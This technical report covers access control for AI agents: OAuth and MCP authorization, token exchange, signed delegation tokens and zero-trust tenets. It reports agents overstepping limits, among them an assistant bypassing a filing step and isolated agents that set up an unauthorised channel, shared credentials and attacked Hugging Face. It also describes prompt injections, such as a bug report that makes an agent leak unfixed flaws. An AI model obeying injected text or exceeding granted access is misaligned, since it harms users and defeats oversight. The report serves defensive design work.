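| A hostile text adds a second recipient | The agent sends the message, and Maria sees nothing | The message no longer matches, so Maria gets a new request with both addresses |
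| Someone steals the permission three weeks later | The thief can read her mailbox | It has expired |
| What the log shows | Maria allowed mail access | Maria approved this text for Lena |
| What can still go wrong | Anything the mailbox allows | Maria approves without reading, or doesn't know that the number is confidential |

The specific request protects Maria only if something enforces it. An ordinary permission to send mail doesn't name a recipient, so an agent whose token carries that permission can email anyone, regardless of what she approved. The company needs a credential broker that sends only the message she approved.

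If the message had an attachment, the approval request would also have to state where the attachment's contents came from. Otherwise, Maria would be in the same position as the user with report.csv. Some material should never reach an approval prompt. Anthropic's classifier blocks sending secrets to an outside address even if the user asks, so anyone who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

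## Protocols for delegating limited authority to agents

Maria's permission for an agent to send one message to Lena works only if a protocol can express it, pass it to the agent and let the mail service check it. OAuth can do part of this, but its designers meant it to let a person connect one program to one service, and using agents differs from that in several ways.

### What OAuth assumes

Suppose a photo-printing website asks for access to a user's online album. The user is at a browser and can read the consent screen. The website does only what its programmers wrote, so a short list of scopes covers everything it will need. It fetches the photos itself, and the company that stores them also runs the authorization server that issues the website's access token.

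Maria's agent can break all of these assumptions in one afternoon. She may be on a flight when it needs a new permission. It decides how to produce the report and may take steps that no scope covers. It hands the counting to a database agent, and if that agent belongs to an outside analytics company, the company's servers may not accept a token issued by Maria's employer.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth 2.0 handles a single hand-over of authority well, but has no standard way to pass authority along a chain, get approval across organisations while the user is away, or match scopes to an agent's abilities. Prakash (2026) adds in *AIP* that only the authorization server can narrow a token, so an agent passing on part of its authority must first request a narrower token from the server.

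Ibrahim and Li (2026) object in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, even if circumstances change while the agent works. The objection is weaker when a service applies its own current rules to each request. Ibrahim and Li also point out that a scope records what the user approved, while the service that holds the data decides whether to allow access.

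### MCP's current rules

An MCP server that communicates over HTTP and uses MCP's optional authorization should follow OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. That advice includes PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which protects the temporary code that the authorization server sends back through the user's browser.

1. Before opening the browser, the agent's software makes up a long random string. It keeps the string secret and sends the authorization server a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original.
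2. The server stores the hash with Maria's approval and returns the temporary code.
3. To trade the code for a token, the software must present the random string. The server hashes the string and compares the result with the stored hash.

With Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), a program that intercepts an authorization code can't redeem it without a secret string held by the client that requested the code. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a client to stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for PKCE.

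MCP's rule that each token works at only one server relies on the token's audience, which records the server the client named when it asked for the token. If Maria also connects her agent to a badly run weather service, someone who steals the weather token can't use it to read her repository. Prakash dates MCP's adoption of OAuth to 2026, but in June 2025 Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients to name the target server.

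When an MCP client requests a token, it must name the MCP server the token is for, even though some authorization servers ignore the name. An MCP server that relies on one of those authorization servers needs another way to confirm that a token is meant for it.

MCP also forbids a server to pass on the token it receives. When Maria's agent calls the repository's MCP server, that server must call the code-hosting service with a second token, issued by the service's own authorization server. If it forwarded the agent's token instead, the code-hosting service could record the wrong caller, and anyone with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a relay. MCP's *Security Best Practices* adds that forwarding can bypass the MCP server's controls, such as request limits.

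The second token creates a different risk when one MCP server connects many agents to the same outside service, which may treat them all as a single program. After Maria approves that program once, her browser may hold a cookie that makes the service skip the consent screen next time. An attacker could then register a new client with the MCP server, get Maria to click a link, and obtain access under her old approval. This is a confused deputy problem, because the MCP server uses an approval that Maria gave for something else. The MCP server can prevent the attack by asking for consent for each client separately, showing the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address that will receive the code.

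The July 2026 revision added a check on which server sent the code. An agent deals with many authorization servers, and a hostile one could trick it into handing over a code that an honest one issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the agent sends its secret string along with the code. The client therefore has to record which server it expects a reply from and compare that with the name in the reply. For now, the revision only recommends that servers include their name, so a client may proceed without it if the server hasn't advertised that it sends one.

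### Permissions that only grow

When a server refuses a request because the client's token lacks a scope, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) advises the client to request a new token that combines the missing scope with every scope it requested before. This keeps the user from losing one permission when granting another, but it fits poorly with least privilege because the new token may include permissions the current request doesn't need.

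Suppose a developer's agent starts on Monday with permission to read repositories. On Tuesday she lets it correct a spelling mistake, which takes write permission. Every token it requests after that allows both reading and writing, unless the client starts again with a smaller set of permissions. Someone who steals a token on Friday could change the code, even though the agent has needed to write only once.

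*PORTICO*, a system reviewed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, issues a time-limited permission for each subtask and withdraws it as soon as the subtask ends. An MCP client could get a similar result by keeping a separate token for each task, though this would require more approvals.

### Exchanging one token for another

When Maria's report agent hands the counting to a database agent, the database agent needs a token that the customer database will accept. It can get one through token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues (RFC 8693).

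1. The database agent sends the authorization server the token that it received from the report agent. This subject token shows whose authority the agent wants to use.
2. It adds a credential of its own, the actor token, which shows who will be using that authority.
3. It names the service it wants to call and the scope it needs there.
4. The authorization server checks both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new token.

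Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce impersonation. With one, the server may issue a token whose contents look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "database-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "customers:count",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "exp": 1796400300
}
```

| Field | What it holds | How the customer database uses it |
|---|---|---|
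| `sub` (subject) | Maria, whose authority the agent is using | Checks whether Maria may count customers |
| `act` (actor) | The database agent, with the earlier report agent nested inside | Checks whether the database agent may act here |
| `scope` | Counting customers | Refuses any other kind of request |
| `aud` (audience) | The customer database | Would refuse a token meant for another service |
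| `exp` (expiry) | 16:05 UTC on Friday 4 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Refuses the token after that time |

The example shows scope attenuation, since the database agent receives less authority than the report agent, which could also read the repository and post in the chat. The exchange protocol doesn't guarantee attenuation, because Jones and colleagues leave the decision to the authorization server. A server with a careless policy could give the database agent as much authority as the report agent had, or more.

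An agent can also accidentally request more access than it needs. If it requests one token for several services, each scope applies at each service. A token with the scopes "read" and "delete" for both the database and the mail server carries four rights, including the right to delete mail. An agent should therefore request a separate token for each service.

The authorization server should also authenticate the agent before exchanging any token. Otherwise, someone who steals one token could exchange it for tokens to other services.

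### Does the new token record the chain?

The token above records the authorization chain behind it, with the database agent as the current actor and the report agent as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues describe nested actors as a "history trail" back to the original request. Prakash argues that token exchange produces a new token with no record of this chain, but that is true only where the authorization server issues an impersonation token or leaves out the earlier actors, which the standard allows.

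The nested record enforces very little, though. Under the standard, a service must base its decision on only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are for information only. If the customer database follows the standard, it can't refuse a request on the grounds that a compromised agent handled it earlier in the chain.

The nested entries contain only identities, not the scope the report agent had or when it expired. An auditor who reads the token can see that authority passed from one agent to the next, but not whether it narrowed on the way.

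In OAuth token exchange, the authorization server signs the whole token and the agents don't sign their own steps, so the delegation history is only as reliable as the server's information. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a note to the mailing list of the group that maintains OAuth, describes how a compromised agent could exploit this by combining a token from one person's workflow with another agent's credential from an unrelated workflow. Both are genuine, so the server may issue a valid token for a delegation that never happened.

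The note rates this weakness as critical for systems that use the history to control access, enforce other policies or keep an audit trail. The fabricated token still has a limited scope and audience. Two defences are available now. The subject token can list who may act for its owner in its `may_act` field, though this won't help if the compromised agent is on the list. The company can also keep its own record of hand-overs and check each chain against it.

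*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft that proposes common rules for building and checking the delegation history, or actor chain. A company can rely on the authorization server to attest to the chain, or it can also require each agent to sign its own step, with a running hash that ties the step to those before it. The company also decides whether a service sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent.

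That choice trades off privacy against control. An outside supplier doesn't need to know which internal agents handled Maria's request, but a bank that accepts payments only if a fraud-checking agent took part has to see that agent in the chain. The draft doesn't cover workflows that split and rejoin, such as when a manager agent sends out three helpers and combines their answers.

### Describing the exact action

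A scope such as `customers:count` can't express "count the customers affected by this week's changes, once". Rich authorization requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023, let a program send a structured description of the access it is requesting, alongside or instead of scopes. For Maria's report, the description could give the type of request (customer query), the action (count), the place (the customer database) and the period (27 November to 4 December). The authorization server can show Maria these details, and the database can check the query against them.

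The extension standardises the overall format and a few common fields. Each service still has to define its own types of request, so a description that works with one company's database may not work with another's. Someone also has to translate Maria's wishes into the fields, and in practice the agent will often do it.

Approval is harder when Maria is away from the browser that the usual OAuth flow relies on. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets her approve on another device. The agent's software contacts the authorization server directly and specifies which user to ask. The server sends a prompt to Maria's phone, and if she approves, the software collects the token.

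The two standards work well together because the phone can show details that the authorization server built from the structured description, and the service can enforce those same details.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that approval through CIBA can't keep up with autonomous agents, and a rough calculation supports them. If a company runs 200 agents and each asks for approval three times a day, people have to answer 600 prompts a day. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds per decision for detailed prompts, so answering them all would take five and a half hours. If each agent asks only once a fortnight, the company gets about 14 prompts a day, which take less than eight minutes. CIBA therefore suits rare, consequential actions, but it can't replace limits that are enforced without human approval.

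### Calculating what the last agent may do

An agent's effective authority should be the intersection of the user's rights, the agent's own limits and the scope of the task, so that the agent can do only what all three allow.

Each further agent adds its own limits and its own task. For Maria, the report agent (1) and the database agent (2), the database agent's effective authority is:

*E*₂ = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *T*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *T*₂

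| Action | Maria's rights | Report agent's limits | Weekly report | Database agent's limits | Counting job | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both agents |
| Read the repository | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Report agent |
| Post in the team chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Report agent |
| List customers' addresses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Neither agent |
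| Delete customer records | No | No | No | Yes | No | Neither agent |

The row for deleting records matters most for security. The database agent may delete records for an administrator but not for Maria, who lacks that right herself. If the database checked only the agent's rights, anyone who could send the agent a request could have records deleted. If the code-hosting service checked only Maria's rights, the database agent could exceed its own limits and read the repository as soon as someone issued it a broad enough token.

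The information needed for this calculation is rarely in one place. The database stores Maria's rights, a company register may hold the agents' limits, and the token carries the task's scope. Ibrahim and Li therefore check an agent's delegation and scope as well as the existing user rules, and a request must pass both.

Amounts and deadlines follow the same logic, and the smallest value applies. If Maria may spend $5,000, her agent may spend $500 and the task is capped at $50, the limit is $50. But this rule only caps each delegation. An agent with a $50 limit could give ten helpers $20 each, which is within the limit for each helper but lets them spend $200 together, so some system has to keep a running total.

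### Narrowing a token without asking the server

OAuth requires a new token each time a token's permissions are narrowed. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let the holder add restrictions itself. They use a keyed hash (HMAC), which turns a secret and a piece of text into a code that nobody without the secret can produce.

1. The customer database keeps a secret root key. It issues a token with the text "may query customers" and a code *c*₀, computed from the root key and that text.
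2. The report agent adds "count only". It computes *c*₁ = HMAC(*c*₀, "count only") and sends the database agent both pieces of text with *c*₁, but not *c*₀.
3. The database agent presents the token. The database starts from its root key, repeats both calculations and checks that it arrives at *c*₁.

The database agent could add a further restriction, such as "before 16:05", by repeating the second step. It can't remove "count only", because that would require *c*₀, which nobody can compute from *c*₁. Attenuation therefore depends on the mathematics rather than on a server's policy.

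According to Prakash, the main drawback of macaroons is that the database needs the root key to check a token, and anyone with that key can also create tokens. This is harmless while only the database checks tokens, but if an outside company's servers also had to check them, that company could forge them. Prakash also finds macaroon restrictions too simple for conditional rules.

Public-key signatures remove the need for a shared secret, because the public key that verifies signatures can't create them. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit, a token format based on these signatures. A Biscuit token is a chain of signed blocks, and each agent adds a block.

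In Prakash's example, a person's system signs the first block, which permits searching and email, caps the cost at $5, allows at most three hand-overs and expires after 30 minutes. The manager agent adds a block that lets a research agent search but not send email, limits the cost to $1 and notes the purpose. The search tool checks every block, and verification fails if a later block widens the permissions or extends the deadline. Afterwards the research agent can add a block recording the result and the cost, but this record is only the agent's own account unless someone else also signs it.

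Macaroons and AIP tokens limit what each holder can do but not who can hold them. A service that accepts one of these tokens on its own will also accept a stolen copy, so they still need to be bound to a private key, the protection used for other tokens.

### Four places to keep the limits

Four proposals for delegating authority to agents differ mainly in where they keep the limits on that authority. Authenticated delegation, which South and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the limits in a token. It extends OAuth and its companion login standard, OpenID Connect, with one token that describes the agent and another that records what the user has delegated to it. Its main attraction is that a company can keep its existing login system. Zhou and Zhang classify records of this kind as support for a decision, which the service still has to enforce. The proposal is a design and has no performance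 tests.

AIP also keeps the limits in the token, but agents extend the token themselves without contacting a server.

Ibrahim and Li keep permissions in a graph that services consult. The graph records relationships, such as "Maria owns this document", and a person's rights follow from these relationships. Ibrahim and Li's method adds agents and delegations to a company's existing graph. A delegation can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement that the agent work inside the company's network. They support the method with formal proofs and with speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions. The proofs can establish that the added rules combine correctly with the existing ones, but not that an administrator has recorded the right relationships.

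Credential brokers hold credentials and the limits on their use outside the agent. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, *MiniScope* selects the permissions an agent's proposed plan needs, then carries out the agent's requests throughout a session without revealing reusable credentials.

| Proposal | Where the limits are | Who can narrow them | What makes it hard to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation | In a token linked to the user's and the agent's identities | The user or the token's issuer | Services must understand the new tokens |
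| AIP | In a chain of signed blocks | Each agent that passes the token on | Tools must check a new token format |
| Relationship graph | In a central record of permissions | Whoever may add a delegation | Every service must consult the record |
| MiniScope | In a broker between the agent and its tools | The broker, to fit the plan | Every call must go through the broker |

A company can combine these approaches. For example, a broker can check a relationship graph before using a credential and log the delegation chain from an AIP token. Prakash also presents AIP as an addition to MCP's use of OAuth, which secures the connection between an agent and a tool. Token exchange and a broker may be enough for a company that runs all its own agents and tools. Signed chains are more useful when agents from several companies work on one task.

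A broker concentrates risk because it holds the credentials of every agent it serves. Salesloft's Drift was in a similar position when intruders stole its tokens and reached the data of hundreds of customers.

### What AIP's tests measure

Prakash reports speed and security tests for AIP. Checking a simple one-step token took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 milliseconds in Python. Each added block took up 340 to 380 bytes, so a token with five hand-overs stayed under 2.5 kilobytes, small enough to send with a web request. In ten runs of a task that two agents shared, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%, and the language model took almost all the rest.

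These figures show that the cryptography won't slow agents down. The tool-call tests ran on a single machine, though, so they probably leave out the time needed to fetch another company's identity record over the internet.

AIP rejected all 600 simulated attacks, which were six kinds of attack tried 100 times each. A signature check normally gives the same answer every time, so the test is closer to six results than to 600. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six kinds, including expired tokens, forged tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the scope.

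In the comparison, the ordinary tokens did not catch an agent that passed authority on too many times or one that left the purpose of a delegation blank, because they had no rules against either. AIP has rules against both, but a company could add similar rules to ordinary tokens. AIP's purpose rule is also easy to satisfy, because any text will do, even the word "task".

Under AIP, the tool checks that the spending limit in the token isn't negative, but it doesn't track what the agent has spent. Ten research agents with $1 limits could therefore spend $10 in total under a person's $5 limit. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

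### Cancelling authority across a chain

Suppose the authorization server issues the report agent a one-hour token at 9:00. At 9:59 the database agent exchanges it for its own one-hour token, which expires at 10:59. If Maria revokes the report agent's token a moment later, the database agent's token may keep working for almost an hour. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. An authorization server can revoke the new token along with the old one, but the standard doesn't require it.

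The server could also make the new token expire no later than the old one. AIP builds this rule into its tokens, so the database agent's permission would end at 10:00. This limits the delay, but Maria still couldn't cancel the permission immediately. The first version of AIP relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour, with a published list of revoked keys as an option for high-security uses.

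Cancelling a delegation is simpler with a relationship graph, because the company can delete the connection between Maria and the report agent. Later requests that depend on that connection fail, provided the service checks the graph each time instead of reusing a stored answer.

Cancellation is more complicated when people share an agent. If Maria and her colleague Tom both use the report agent, Maria's cancellation shouldn't stop Tom's work. *VERA*, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, removes one connection but keeps a shared agent's access as long as an independent path of authority remains. The service must then also check whom each request is for, or the agent could continue Maria's cancelled task with Tom's authority.

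### Trust between organisations

Inside one company, every service can trust the same authorization server. But when Maria's agent gives work to an agent at an analytics supplier, the supplier's services have to decide whether to accept a token from her company. Prakash notes that OAuth gives them no way to do this unless the companies have already set up a connection.

Agents can advertise their identities through Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, but Prakash warns that these identities are self-declared. AIP ties a long-lived agent to its company's web domain, where the company publishes a signed record with the agent's public key.

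A signature on that record gives less protection than Prakash implies. Prakash argues that a forged record would fail verification unless the attacker had the agent's private key. But an attacker who takes over the website could also replace the public key and sign the new record with the matching private key. A service would detect the change only if it had stored the original key from an earlier interaction or could check it somewhere else.

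A genuine signature doesn't show what the signer may ask for. The supplier can verify that the request came from Maria's company without knowing whether the company's contract covers the data she wants. The two companies have to agree on what the contract covers and turn that agreement into rules.

MCP addresses a narrower risk, that an agent will use a login from one organisation with another. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client to store each login with the name of the authorization server that issued it and not to use it elsewhere. If a tool moves to a different authorization server, the client must register again.

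Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial systems for agent identity use incompatible credential formats, rely on different sources of trust and define delegation differently, so two companies with sound systems may still be unable to accept each other's agents.

### Turning a request into a scope

All of these protocols start from a defined scope, but people give agents instructions in ordinary language, and the same instruction can call for different scopes. Suppose Maria tells her agent, "Let the affected customers know." If she wants a notice on the company's status page, the agent needs permission to publish one page. If she wants it to write to all 212 customers, it needs access to their addresses and permission to send mail in the company's name.

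Several systems try to translate a task into permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe one that issues tokens with the scopes that best match the meaning of the task. MiniScope derives permissions from the agent's plan, so a plan to send 212 emails would get permission to send mail. Conseca derives its rules only from material the company marked as trusted, which prevents a hostile bug report from shaping them.

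Later checks don't catch an error at this stage. Scope attenuation ensures that no agent gets more than the first scope allowed, but it doesn't check whether that scope was right. If the translation wrongly includes customers' addresses, the agent will receive that permission even when every signature in the chain is valid.

Ibrahim and Li suggest limiting which resources an agent can reach, because nobody can list every action it might take. For example, a company could let an agent edit proposals but not budgets. Such limits are easier for a person to write and check than a list of commands.

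Limits that list only what an agent must not do are less reliable than limits that list what it may do. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviews a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the method of evasion. A list of permitted resources fails more safely, because an agent can't reach anything left off the list.

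Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes, one of which is checking an agent's actions against the user's intent. Structured requests and phone approvals let Maria correct a wrong translation before it takes effect, if she notices it.

### Misuse within the scope

An agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Prakash states that AIP doesn't address an agent that uses a permitted tool for a harmful purpose, and Prasad and colleagues exclude the safety of a request's contents from their draft.

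The harm can be accidental. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reviews an experiment in which coding agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in that survey addresses this behaviour.

Even the narrowest permission in Maria's example can reveal more than she intended. The database agent may only count customers, but if it can choose any filter, it could count the customers named Lena Hoffmann who live in a particular street and complain about late deliveries. A count of 1 would confirm that she lives there and has complained, although the agent never saw her record. Every field in the token is correct, and the intersection of rights permits the query.

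A database can keep an agent from using counts to learn about one person by offering a fixed set of counts or by refusing to return any count below ten. If it only enforces the minimum, an agent could still count a group of 50, count it again without one person and subtract. Detecting this requires a record of earlier queries. Zhou and Zhang describe *Bounded Agents*, a system that keeps such a record for each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. A company would have to know which combinations to forbid, and an agent could evade the check by spreading its queries over several sessions unless the record covered them all.

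## Which zero-trust tenets fit AI agents

*Bounded Agents* refuses some queries because of what an agent asked earlier, even when its token permits them. Zero trust similarly holds that permission should depend on the circumstances of a request as well as the credential. NIST set out the approach in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). The standard predates agents built on language models, but its term for a requester, "subject", covers programs as well as people.

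### Decision points and enforcement points

Companies used to defend the edge of their network and trust everything inside it, so an intruder who got in could move from one system to the next. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the problem with this design in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust". Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege access decisions on each request, assuming the network is compromised.

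A company applies zero trust with two components. A policy decision point determines whether a connection to a resource should open, and a policy enforcement point opens and closes it. For example, when Maria's agent asks for the week's customer count, the decision point determines whether the agent may connect to the customer data, and the enforcement point opens the connection only if it may.

1. The enforcement point in front of the customer database receives the request and passes it to the decision point.
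2. Inside the decision point, the policy engine weighs the rules for the database, the rights of Maria and her agent, the state of the machine and any current threat warnings.
3. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator, the decision point's other half, tells the enforcement point to open the connection. It may also issue a credential for the session.
4. The enforcement point monitors the connection and closes it when the session ends or the decision changes.

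Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the same checkpoint is trusted. They advise keeping that area as small as possible. An MCP server that accepts one valid token for all of its forty tools has a large trusted area, and a separate check for each tool would shrink it.

Enforcement points run outside the model, so malicious text that misleads an agent doesn't change their rules. But their placement matters. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the assistant skipped the filing step and called the permission system directly, which a check on the filing tool would have missed.

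### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal goal and accept that a company may not fully implement all of them. The table summarizes each tenet and how well it fits AI agents.

| Tenet | What it requires | Verdict for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat all data sources and computing services as resources | Holds with a change: add tools, memory and other agents |
| 2 | Secure all communication, wherever it takes place | Holds as written |
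| 3 | Grant access to each resource per session, with least privilege | Holds with a change: end the session with the task |
| 4 | Decide by a policy that reflects the current state of the requester, program and device | Holds with a change: judge the agent and the person together |
| 5 | Monitor the integrity and security of every device and program | Leaves the main risk untouched |
| 6 | Authenticate and authorize before access, and keep re-evaluating | Holds as written |
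| 7 | Collect information about systems and requests, and use it to improve security | Holds with a change: separate the agent's records from the person's |

### What counts as a resource

If a company lists its customer database as a resource but not the agent's memory, it leaves any records copied into the agent's notes unprotected. The memory needs rules for writing as well as reading. Suppose a hostile bug report leads Maria's agent to add a line to its notes. The next Friday, the agent starts a new session with a fresh token and a valid login, and reads that line before it begins work.

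In the 2020 standard, a resource is something a subject uses, but anything an agent reads can also change what it does next. The company therefore has to control who may write to the agent's memory, its tool descriptions and the documents it consults.

An agent is a resource when it receives a request and a subject when it makes one. Maria's database agent is both within seconds, so it needs a check on each side. Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody has registered. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes an incident that occurred during cybersecurity evaluations of OpenAI agents and was investigated by the evaluation organisation METR. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation set up an unauthorised channel, and around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents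 had found working credentials and passed access information to each other. A company can't put an enforcement point on a channel it doesn't know about, so the safer default is to block traffic between agents unless someone has approved it.

### Secure channels carry hostile text

Following the second tenet would have kept O'Reilly out of the OpenClaw panels. The tenet rules out trust based on location, but OpenClaw approved connections that seemed to come from its own machine. The same rule should apply to connections between agents and tools on the same laptop.

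Rose and colleagues want every connection to provide confidentiality, integrity and source authentication. When Maria's agent fetches a bug report, these protections establish that the text came unaltered from the code-hosting service, but not who wrote it or whether the agent should act on it.

### Sessions that last for days

The standard's definition of zero trust refers to decisions on each request, but its third tenet refers to sessions and allows the requester to have been checked only "sometime recently". That is reasonable for an employee who logs in each morning. But an agent that sends a request every 30 seconds from 9:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday makes 8,640 requests in one session.

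If an agent makes 8,640 requests over a 72-hour weekend, fifteen-minute tokens would split them into 288 periods of 30 requests. This limits how long a thief can use a copied token, but each renewal usually checks only whether the agent still holds its grant, so it would not detect that the agent had drifted from Friday's job to something else by Sunday. An agent's session should therefore end with its task. An agent assigned to count customers should lose that permission once it has counted them, and a payment or deletion should need a separate authorization decision.

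The rest of the tenet, including separate authorization for each resource, suits agents as it stands.

### Behaviour as evidence

The fourth tenet lets a policy take a requester's normal behaviour into account. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel employee who usually opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and triggers an alert if the number suddenly passes 100. This method would suit Maria's report agent, which does the same job every Friday. It suits a general assistant less well, because the assistant may open 400 records in a day only because someone asked for an audit.

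To decide whether to grant a request, a company can require every condition in a list to hold, or it can add up the evidence into a score. Scores are risky with agents because strong evidence in one area can make up for abnormal behaviour. Suppose a valid identity earns 40 points, a well-maintained machine 30 and normal behaviour 30, and a request needs 70. A misled agent with a valid identity on a well-maintained machine scores 70 and passes with no points for behaviour. Making normal behaviour a separate condition would block that request, though it will also stop more legitimate ones.

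Individually harmless requests can cause harm when combined. In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST asks how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent combines from several sources, and whether a user may see the combined answer. The zero-trust tenets don't answer these questions because they set policy for access to individual resources.

### A healthy machine and a misled agent

Security posture means the condition of a device or program, such as its version, its patches and whether anyone has altered it. A company can measure an agent's posture by comparing its model version, system prompt, tools and configuration with an approved copy. That comparison would have revealed HiddenLayer's change to the file that OpenClaw reads with its system prompt. It would also help with what the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, calls "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities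 change while its level of trust stays the same. This could happen when a company switches to a more capable model and keeps the old permissions.

An agent that reads a hostile bug report still runs the same model with the same prompt on the same patched machine, so none of these measurements changes. Only the text in its context is different. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a certificate for a running process authenticates "the container and not the content", so it can't guarantee what the process will do next. They add that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs, which limits what any check before the action can establish.

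A company could treat an agent's context as part of the agent's security posture. The policy engine would then restrict the agent's tools once it has read untrusted text, as MITRE's mitigation M0030 advises. Rose and colleagues didn't include such a rule, probably because a laptop's condition doesn't depend on what its owner reads.

### Checks before access

The sixth tenet works for agents because it doesn't prescribe one kind of login. Rose and colleagues expect multi-factor login for some or all resources, but an agent can instead prove that it holds a private key. For high-risk actions that need a person's confirmation, Biometric Update recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on the person's device).

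### Two users under one name

When an agent uses a person's login, the attribution gap that OWASP lists under ASI03 also makes the person harder to monitor. Suppose Maria opens 25 customer records a day, and her agent opens up to 500 under the same account. An alert set at 100 would keep going off, so the security team raises it to 600. On a day when the agent is idle, a thief with Maria's password could copy 575 records without triggering the alert. With separate accounts, Maria's limit could stay at 100, and the thief could copy only 75.

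Separate accounts don't show why the agent made a request. That requires more detailed logs, including what the agent had read beforehand. These logs are risky to keep because agents' transcripts often contain secrets, and Rose and colleagues warn that stored monitoring data becomes a target for attackers.

### A request that passes every check

Suppose Maria's agent gets another Friday job, reading the week's code changes and replying to the people whose public bug reports those changes fixed. Its token lasts 15 minutes, permits only reading the repository and commenting on bug reports, and works only with a private key on the agent's machine.

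The agent replies to reports 511 and 512, whose bugs have been fixed. Whoever filed 512 has added a sentence telling AI tools to list any other known problems. As part of its job, the agent has read a file changed that week that describes security flaws the company hasn't fixed yet. It copies the list of flaws into its reply.

| What the company checks | Reply to report 511 | Reply to report 512 |
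|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The report agent, for Maria | The report agent, for Maria |
| Token | Valid and bound to the agent's key | Valid and bound to the agent's key |
| Permission | May comment on bug reports | May comment on bug reports |
| Machine and software | Patched and approved | Patched and approved |
| Behaviour | One of about ten replies on a Friday | One of about ten replies on a Friday |
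| Log entry | "report-agent, for maria, commented on 511" | "report-agent, for maria, commented on 512" |
| Text of the reply | Says that the bug is fixed | Lists flaws that attackers could use |

Only the last row shows a difference that matters, and no tenet requires checking it. A policy based only on the first five rows will give both requests the same answer, however often it runs. The missing check is whether the person whose authority the agent is using asked for this action or someone else did.

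Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might trick it into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. Their warning concerns agents that help manage a zero-trust system, and none of the seven tenets addresses this risk.

### Are separate identities enough?

One position is that the zero-trust tenets need no additions once each agent has its own identity. NIST's 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* comes closest to this position. It attributes today's problems to old mistakes, such as shared credentials, static keys and overly broad access, and predicts that solutions will grow out of established practice. Companies that answered NIST's request for information on securing agents made similar arguments. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare were among those that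 called for agents to have their own verifiable identities, with limited authority that a company can revoke at machine speed. Ericsson described agents as "new insiders" under zero trust.

A lot of evidence supports this position. The Drift tokens gave more access than a support chatbot needs, and the Entra intruders found a long-lived client secret. Existing security principles explain both failures. Giving an agent its own identity also allows decisions that a borrowed login rules out. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes an agent working on an engineer's infrastructure that would carry both its own identity and the engineer's. The agent could propose a change, but applying it would require a separate permission and the same review as a person's change.

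Ericsson's comparison also shows the limit of this position. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious insider may still reach whatever the insider's account permits. The agent that replied to report 512 could do the same, though it had no malice of its own. Thakker notes that the same limit applies to short-lived credentials and the proxies that attach them. NIST also warns that even a strictly limited agent may gain more rights by exploiting a flaw or picking up a forgotten credential.

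### Moving the check to each action

A second position is that authorizing an agent only at the start of a task isn't enough. A reader who commented on NIST's post observed that an agent can switch tools, delegate work or find another path to its goal. The company can then lose track of whether the work still matches the authority it first granted, even if every identity and each authorization is valid.

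Biometric Update gives an example in which a person confirms one action. An employee, Emily, asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The workflow takes her identity from her login, finds the dashboard's system identifier and checks that she is allowed to request access. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access.

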